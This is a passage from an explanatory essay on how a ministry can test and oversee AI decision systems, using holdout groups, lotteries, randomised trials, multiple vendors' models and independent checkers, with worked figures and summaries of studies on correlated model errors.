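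Made-up figures show how far a trial can go wrong:

| Officials who | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| have never had the tool | 80% |
| are using it for the first time | 85% |
| have used it for months | 82% |
| have just lost it after months of use | 76% |

A ministry deciding whether to give everyone the tool wants to compare 82% with 80%, a gain of 2 points. Wang and Baiocchi call this difference the global effect, which is the sum of an immediate effect of +5 points and a habituation effect of −3 points. They call the difference between 76% and 80% the skilling effect. Here it is a loss of 4 points, because officials have become worse at deciding alone.

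Now suppose a computer selects the cases in which an official sees the tool's advice. Suppose also that using the tool half the time changes officials' habits as much as using it all the time. After some months, the trial compares 82% with the advice to 76% without it, so the tool appears to add 6 points, three times its real benefit.

Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning officials instead of cases. Some officials always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it on staggered dates. This "stepped double wedge" design can estimate all four effects, though the results are noisier than in simpler trials. The proposal covers tools that make a single recommendation and don't change during the trial, which leaves out many language models. Where copies decide alone, habituation is less of a concern because a copy doesn't tire of alerts. But if copies save notes and consult them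 in later cases, notes made under one instruction could still affect decisions made under the other.

### A randomised trial in child protection

*Better Together?* reports a child-protection trial that ran for 17 months from November 2020 in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Each household was randomly assigned to one of two groups the first time it came up. For one group, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted each child's risk of being placed in foster care within two years. For the other, the team saw no score and discussed the case as usual.

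The researchers assigned whole households because a team makes one decision for all the children in a home. A family that was reported again stayed in its original group, so children in the group without the score did not move into the group with it. The sample was 4,681 children. In their power calculations, the researchers assumed an average of two children per household and a correlation of 0.4 between them. By the formula above, these assumptions raise the number of children needed by a factor of 1.4.

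The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which did not depend on what the social workers chose to write down. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations in the group with the score. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4.6% of the time. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child, but the equivalent probability for that result is 6.8%, above the usual 5% limit. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not the way to combine them, so the evidence for a benefit is good but not conclusive.

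The evidence that access to the score halved disparities in harm is weaker, because the trial's results are also consistent with no reduction. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result for the disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and income taken together, but that result came from an error in how the researchers used their statistical software.

Without a control group, the county could easily have missed the improvement, because its count of investigations would not have revealed it. Teams with the score did not investigate more families overall, or more children with high scores, than the control group did. But the children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than the uninvestigated children in the control group. The teams seem to have become better at recognising which children could safely go without an investigation.

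The same social workers handled both groups, so Wang and Baiocchi's concern applies here. If workers applied what they learned from the scores to cases without scores, the trial would understate the benefit, as the researchers point out. If they had come to rely on the scores and did worse without them, the trial would overstate it. Supervisors said workers had not become overly reliant, and the effect was similar across the first three quarters of the trial, but the estimates for each quarter are imprecise.

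The researchers could not add a group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law required investigations of some allegations regardless of the score and did not allow investigations of others.

### Keeping a holdout group

When the trial ended, the score became available for every child who was reported again, so the county lost its comparison group. An agency that wants to keep checking a model can leave a randomly chosen holdout group on the old procedure. A few thousand cases may be enough to detect a one-percentage-point rise in the error rate.

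Developers may need a larger holdout group if they want to retrain the model. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) explains why, using a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give women with high scores aspirin, which lowers their risk. If developers then retrain the score on these women's records, it will rate similar women as fairly safe, and doctors may stop giving them the aspirin that kept them safe. A housing ministry could make the same mistake if it used a model to predict which tenants would fall into arrears, sent advisers to those tenants, and then retrained the model on the results.

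Women in the holdout group receive no score, and their doctors treat them as they would have before the score existed. Their records therefore show the risk the score is supposed to predict. Developers can't simply use the records of women who received a score but no aspirin, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

A larger holdout group gives developers better data but leaves more people without the benefit of the model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

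total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here N is the total number of people and n is the number in the holdout group. The average cost per person in that group is k₁, which includes the harm they suffer and the cost of treating them. For everyone else the average cost is k₂(n), which falls as n grows because the model has learned from more cases. The holdout group's costs arise now, while the people who benefit come after the update.

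Suppose N is 1,000,000, k₁ is 1 and k₂(n) is 0.5 + 10/√n. With 400 people in the holdout group, the model is no better than the old procedure, since 0.5 + 10/20 = 1. With unlimited data, it would halve the cost per person.

| Holdout group | Cost per person under the model | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.00 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 604,000 |
| 48,000 | 0.55 | 567,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.53 | 578,000 |
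| 200,000 | 0.52 | 618,000 |

The total is lowest with a holdout group of about 48,000. At that point, moving one more person into the group adds about 0.45 to the total, because that person loses the benefit of the model. The extra data lowers the total by about the same amount, a little under half a millionth for each of the other 952,000 people. A ministry doesn't need to hit the number exactly, since doubling the group raises the total by only about 2%.

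The best share to hold out depends heavily on the size of the population. With the same costs, it is about 5% for a million people but 25% for 10,000, or 2,500 people. If 100 regional agencies each served 10,000 people with their own model, they would need to hold out 250,000 people in total, compared with about 50,000 for a single national model. So although a national model removes accidental comparisons, it also reduces the number of people who must be held out for deliberate ones, provided that people in different regions are similar enough for their results to be pooled.

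The calculation assumes that the old procedure does not change. If officials learn from the model which tenants to worry about and apply that knowledge to the holdout group, the comparison becomes less clear. The ministry could give the holdout cases to separate staff. It would also have to keep enough people who know the old procedure, which would reduce the savings from automation.

### Scarce places and lotteries

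A lottery can also be a fair way to decide who gets something when there isn't enough for everyone. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, base this argument on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim. Someone has a claim to a good if fairness requires that they get it, for instance because they need or deserve it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, it would be unfair to give one of them no chance. Broome adds that a slightly weaker claim should still count, so he favours a weighted lottery, in which a stronger claim brings a better chance.

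The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery can be very unfair. Jain and colleagues discuss a version of his objection in which one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with the kidney and the other has a 1% chance. If the second patient won the draw, few people would call the result fair.

Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery. Suppose 1,000 tenants want help from a debt adviser who has 250 places. The 125 tenants with the strongest predicted claims get a place outright. The ranking is least able to separate the next 250, so they enter a weighted lottery for the remaining 125 places. The other 625 get no place.

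The researchers tested this on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, assuming that help should go to people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. When a model picked the quarter of people it ranked highest, 63.3% of them did stay unemployed that long. A partial lottery with the same proportions as in the debt-advice example lowered that figure by about 0.8 percentage points. The loss was small because the model could not predict very well which borderline people would find work.

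Another version defines the borderline by training several models on different samples of the same data. People selected by all the models get a place, and those selected by only some enter the lottery. For one type of model, this put 32% of the places into the lottery and lost 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 points for the same amount of randomisation around the cutoff.

Jain and colleagues want lotteries for fairness, but a ministry could also use them to estimate whether debt advice prevents arrears. It would need to record each tenant's odds and compare winners with losers. The lottery provides overlap only for the borderline tenants, so the ministry would still not know whether the 125 tenants at the top would have managed without help.

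They don't accept natural human variation as a substitute for a designed lottery. Judges and officials are inconsistent, but social biases often concentrate the bad results on the same groups of people, whereas a lottery gives everyone the odds that match their claim. They also exclude criminal justice, because a court must decide whether each defendant is guilty, and defendants' cases don't compete with each other.

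That exception matters for benefits such as the allowance in the housing example, which goes to everyone who meets the conditions. In this respect the allowance is more like a court verdict than a kidney for transplant. The argument from claims supports drawing lots for places with an adviser, but not to decide whether an eligible tenant gets paid.

### Treating like cases differently

In any of these arrangements, two tenants with identical files may be treated differently because of a random number. It seems wrong for a government to do this on purpose, but the alternative isn't necessarily equal treatment. With 1,000 human offices, the tenants' treatment also depended on luck, and usually nobody learned from it. A single untested rule treats everyone alike, but if the rule is bad, it harms everyone. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues make a similar point about risk scores: a holdout group confines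 the harm from poor predictions to some people, while the other ways of updating a score spread it over the whole population. They also accept that if it would be unacceptable for even one person to go without the score, k₁ is in effect infinite and the agency has to manage with a worse model.

Equality before the law is the firmest limit on random assignment. A ministry can't let chance decide whether a tenant has a right that the law gives to everyone in her position. It has more freedom where the law leaves the procedure open, as it may for the choice between a letter and a call, or the date an office changes systems. A random draw at least doesn't depend on a tenant's race, sex or manner. But the ministry would still need legal authority and a reason for the difference, and that reason holds only while it doesn't know which procedure is better. The officials behind Robodebt could not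 have justified randomly assigning people to income averaging, because they already had evidence that averaging produced wrong debts.

In medicine, people normally agree to take part in a trial. For a ministry, consent is harder to obtain and may spoil the comparison. Tenants who agree may be more organised than those who don't answer, and a random draw among volunteers shows only what happens to volunteers. Sometimes asking is hardly possible. In Colorado, families whom the teams decided not to investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them. Consent also means little if a tenant fears that refusing will count against her. For small differences in procedure, the ministry could get independent approval, announce the trial publicly, and let people opt out without giving a reason. These steps become a less adequate substitute for asking as people have more to lose.

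The ministry can promise to backdate payments to everyone in the holdout group if it turns out that the old rule underpaid people and the new one pays them what they are owed. This can make up for lost money, but not for a lost flat or an injured child. The promise may also affect the result, because a tenant who knows she will be repaid can borrow in the meantime and avoid the arrears the ministry wanted to measure.

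Randomizing only borderline cases makes the difference in treatment easier to defend, because neither tenant clearly had the better case. But the lottery would never include tenants whose allowance every copy of the agent is confident about stopping, perhaps because of €2.

For clear cases, the ministry could randomise only in the claimant's favour. If the copies decide to stop 10,000 allowances in a week, the ministry could pick 100 of them at random and continue those payments for three months. Nobody would be worse off than under the rule. At €500 a month, each week's group would cost at most €150,000, and the ministry would need legal permission to make the extra payments. After 40 weeks, it would have 4,000 tenants who kept the allowance by chance, and could compare their arrears with those of tenants who lost it.

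## Different models, local instructions and human offices

Holdout groups and lotteries compare procedures that a ministry has already written, and someone has to keep these comparisons running. A ministry can also let its offices continue to differ by buying models from several vendors, letting each office write its own instructions for one model, or leaving some offices to human officials. Each option keeps some of the variety of the 1,000 human offices, but a fault in something the offices still share can affect all of them.

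### When two models fail together

Suppose the ministry gives half its offices a model from one vendor and half a model from another, and each model gets 5% of cases wrong. To catch mistakes, staff also run every file through the model that didn't decide it. They will miss the cases that both models get wrong:

chance that both err = chance that the first errs × chance that the second errs when the first does

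If two models each err in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both err in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If the second model errs in half the cases where the first does, both err in 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% of cases. With 100,000 cases a week, that is 250 undetected errors in the first situation and 2,500 in the second.

Both situations have two vendors and two models, each with a 5% error rate. The agreement rate is misleading here. On a yes-or-no decision, the independent models agree in 90.5% of cases and the similar ones in 95%, so a manager who prefers agreement would choose the pair in which agreement hides ten times as many errors.

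To measure how independent two models are, the ministry has to count their joint errors. If auditors establish the right answer in 2,000 cases, they should find about 5 joint errors from the independent pair and about 50 from the similar pair. Buying the best model from each vendor may not help much, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

### Twenty-seven programs and one specification

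Engineers hoped for independent errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer accepts the answer that most of the programs give. If the programs fail independently, a majority will very rarely be wrong at the same time.

The classic test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all of them on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

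Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot the 180° case. The shared faults that the researchers examined first all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them.

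Perhaps some parts of the problem were harder than others, but Knight and Leveson point out that why programs fail together doesn't matter for a working system. They tested one small problem, mostly with programmers who had little professional experience. They concluded that voting may help less than it would if the programs failed independently, not that it is useless. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

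In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the same specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the programs the agents wrote, 48 passed all 200 tests. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in all three languages and in programs by agents from different companies.

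Voting still reduced failures, since a single program failed 387 times on average and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. But one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. So voting helped mainly by outvoting one bad program, and did much less to correct the mistake that many programs shared.

### What different vendors' models notice

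Models from different vendors can also differ in ways that matter to an agency. *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of how commercial models interpret the same policy documents. One document was a Biden-era rule on which countries could get the most powerful American AI systems. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all identified it as a national security policy. When the researchers gave them a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, while Grok still treated it as mainly about export controls.

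The full study, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), covered six models and 91 policies. Each model scored every policy from 0 to 100 on 31 items, grouped under national security, safety, civil rights, antitrust and industrial policy. Grok gave one of these five subjects over 80% of the total weight in more than a third of cases. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to identify several goals in a policy.

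Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi, behaved much like Grok, so an agency that bought from all three vendors might still get only one way of reading a document.

The researchers argue that the differences are systematic because they also appeared in a further 883 documents. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but all the models received the same style of prompt, and in the full study the researchers leave to future work whether another prompt would change the pattern. The study also doesn't establish which reading is better. It is good evidence that models from different vendors can direct an official's attention to different things, but weaker evidence that they would decide a benefit claim differently.

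Using several models costs more than using one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the traditional price of N independent programs at about N times the price of one, and notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce. For a ministry, most of the expense is probably the staff time needed to test each model, keep it secure, and rewrite the instructions whenever a vendor changes it.

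The ministry could also lose the difference between models without deciding to. Carvão and colleagues warn that updates may narrow or deepen the differences they found. Two vendors may build on the same model. Or the ministry may compare error rates after a year and cancel its contract with the vendor that makes more errors, which is sensible if it looks only at accuracy.

### One vote for the whole country

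If the ministry has three models, it could also combine them into an ensemble, with all three reading each file and the majority deciding. Hedden and Raghavan use this possibility to defend monoculture. In a simulation, firms hired from 1,000 candidates whose true quality they could only estimate. Hiring was least accurate when all firms shared one estimate of each candidate, more accurate when each firm had its own, and slightly more accurate still when all firms used the average of those separate estimates. An ensemble uses all the available information in every decision, while a firm on its own uses only a small part.

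The simulation assumed independent errors. Three models that are each independently wrong on 5% of cases produce a wrong majority on only about 0.7%:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.0073

Voting among programs written by real models improves reliability less than it would if the programs failed independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote all five, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

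A vote can even do worse than the best single model, as it did in the test on Colombian law. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law*. Some of those answers were probably lucky, since each multiple-choice question got 15 tries, but the majority still often outvoted a correct answer.

If the ensemble works well and the ministry uses it in every office, fewer claimants will get a wrong decision. But the ministry will again have one decision rule for the whole country, so if all three models misread the housing rule, the error will affect claimants nationwide. Even when the models disagree, only the majority decision takes effect. Claimants of a given type will therefore mostly get the same decision, and the ministry can't find out what would have happened to them under the other one.

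The ministry can recover some of that information. If three independent models each err on 5% of cases, the models disagree on about 14% of cases, or 14,250 a week. In one in ten of these, the ministry could let a randomly chosen model decide instead of the majority. This would give it about 1,425 cases a week in which either decision was possible, but it would also add roughly 430 wrong decisions. That is many extra errors, and the ministry would still learn nothing about cases on which all three models agree. A lottery that could only continue payments would be easier to defend.

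### A checker that makes the same mistake

Many organisations use one AI model to check another's work instead of taking a vote. In the example above, a second model that errs independently would miss 250 of the first model's 5,000 weekly errors, but a second copy of the same model may miss nearly all of them. If the housing agent is almost certain to treat a €2 difference as a mismatch, a copy that reads the same file and rule will very probably approve the decision to stop the allowance.

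Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that this failure looks like success, because the people in charge see two agents confidently reach the same conclusion. The institute recommends treating unanimity on unfamiliar or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign.

More checkers add less than one would expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models that judged the quality of answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the researchers estimate that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The formula that measures how much cases from one office overlap gives the same result:

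10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

If the correlation stayed at 0.21, a hundred judges would be equivalent to about 4.6 independent ones, and adding more judges would never raise that number to five.

Using a different kind of AI system may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these may not have been the models' errors, because the human raters had used unwritten conventions or disagreed among themselves.

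The ministry would do better with a checker that works differently. A simple rule could send every stoppage caused by a mismatch of less than €10 to an official, which would catch the €2 error every time. But somebody has to suspect that small mismatches are a problem before they can write that rule. Officials who review a random sample of decisions can also find errors that nobody suspected, as long as they form their own view before they see the model's decision. The ministry can test any of these checkers by adding known errors to the files and counting how many get through.

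### What theory says about shared errors

If one model takes away a tenant's allowance and another decides her appeal, she has a real second chance only if the second model doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study this kind of problem mathematically by asking whether a single set of training data can be used to produce k accurate models that rarely all fail the same person.

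Whether training several models helps a person depends on why a model would get her case wrong. Chance affects training through which examples are in the data and through the random choices the computer makes. Suppose a newly trained model has a 20% chance of getting her case wrong. If that is due to the computer's random choices, developers can train three models on the same data, and the chance that all three get it wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If it is due to the data, all three will get it wrong together about 20% of the time, and training more models on that data will not help.

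Models can share an error when their training data contains no examples of a rare kind of case. Suppose one claimant in 1,000 has an unusual but valid kind of income. A random sample of 1,000 cases has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including no such claimant, and every model trained on a sample without one may reject these claims. With 5,000 cases, the chance falls to about 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing this kind of shared error requires more data, whatever the training method.

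Developers can also split their data and train each model on a separate part. Each model's errors then come from a different sample, so they are independent for any given person's case. But each model has less data to learn from and may be less accurate. Cohen and colleagues suggest that splitting the data can be worth it where the models failing together would be very harmful.

Splitting the data helps less if the models start from the same pretrained model, as many commercial products do. Suppose half of all possible starting models lead to a 40% chance of failing a certain claimant and the other half never fail her, so the average chance is 20%. Two products with separate starting models will both fail her 4% of the time (0.2²). If they share a starting model, the figure is 8%, because the chance that both fail her is 16% (0.4²) half the time and zero otherwise.

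These results concern models that give yes-or-no answers and learn from examples drawn at random. The training text of a large language model isn't drawn at random, so a ministry can't use the formulas to calculate its own risk. The results do explain why it should ask vendors what their models were built from.

### Instructions that each office writes

The ministry can pay for a single model and still get some real differences if each office writes its own instructions. One office could tell its copies to ignore mismatches under €10, another could have them telephone the claimant first, and a third could have them ask for a payslip. Copies usually follow rules this definite, so the three offices would treat claimants differently.

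The copies remain alike in everything the instructions don't mention, such as how they read a badly scanned payslip or interpret irregular earnings. Simply encouraging them to be different probably won't change this. Nogueira and colleagues tried three styles of prompt, including one that asked for unconventional solutions, and the style made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. Changing the model made more difference, though the failures were still far from independent.

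Local instructions are good for discovering new options, because the official who prefers the telephone can write her preference down. They are less good for comparing options, because an office may choose a lenient rule when many of its claimants are hourly workers, and its results would then reflect its claimants as well as its rule. The ministry could collect the ten most promising instructions and assign them to offices at random, which would give it a fair comparison of ideas it might never have thought of.

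The main drawback of local instructions is that they are hard to supervise. Lawyers have 1,000 separate texts to check, and a mistake in one may last a long time because it affects few people. A tenant may also reasonably object that her rights depend on her address. The ministry can reduce the problem by setting the conditions for the allowance centrally and leaving only the procedure to the offices.

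This variety could disappear quickly. A busy manager will copy a neighbouring town's instructions or ask the same AI model to write some. After an embarrassing local error, the ministry may impose a template. The ministry can check whether variety has been lost by running the same 500 test files under every office's instructions once a year. If nearly all the decisions match, any differences between the instructions have little practical effect.

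### Offices that people still run

Human offices can vary in ways nobody has to specify in advance. An official may notice that a claimant is confused, refuse to carry out an absurd instruction, or try a method that appears in no guidance. A holdout group that follows a fixed old procedure provides a comparison, but officials who are free to improve their work can also find a better method than either the model's or the old one.

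People share errors too. Hedden and Raghavan cite research finding that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. Claimants at a human office also face human inconsistency, which was enormous in the Miami asylum cases.

To find out whether the model does better than people, the ministry needs many offices, chosen at random, where people still make the decisions. By the earlier calculation, distinguishing an error rate of 2% from one of 3% takes about 114 offices in each group. If a human decision costs €30 and an automated one €2, keeping people in 114 offices adds about €320,000 a week. A ministry that keeps five human offices for show saves most of that money but will detect only very large differences, though those offices could still produce good ideas and objections.

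The greatest threat to this arrangement may be that officials start using the model themselves. If they paste each file into a chatbot and accept its suggestion, the ministry is paying people to pass on the model's decisions. The ministry could forbid using the model in the human offices, or at least require officials to record their own decision before consulting it.

The comparison can also fail if the ministry sends all the difficult cases to people, because their results will then look bad for reasons unrelated to their skill.

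### What each remedy restores

The table shows how far each remedy addresses the three possible losses: containment of errors, comparison between procedures, and discovery of better options. The entries are judgements based on the evidence and examples so far, and they assume that someone at the ministry acts on the results.

| Remedy | Containment | Comparison | Discovery | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
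| Staged rollout | Strong until the last stage | Good while some offices wait, best if chosen by lot | Little | The ministry expands before it has the results |
| Holdout group | Only for the people in it | Strong for as long as it lasts | Little | Staff forget the old procedure or change it |
| Random choice of instruction for each case | Only for faults in one instruction | Strong, if cases don't affect each other | Only among options already written | One group's cases use up help that the other needs |
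| Several models in different offices | Only for faults the models don't share | Good if offices are chosen by lot | Some | Updates or a shared starting model make them alike |
| Locally written instructions | Only for faults in an instruction | Weak unless assigned by lot | Good | Offices copy one template |
| Human offices | Good for the people they serve | Good if there are enough, chosen by lot | Strong | Officials adopt the model's answers |
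| One ensemble everywhere | Fewer errors, but a shared one reaches everyone | None | Little | The models err together |
| Separate checker | Good for errors it doesn't share | None | Little, unless a person does the checking | The checker repeats the error |
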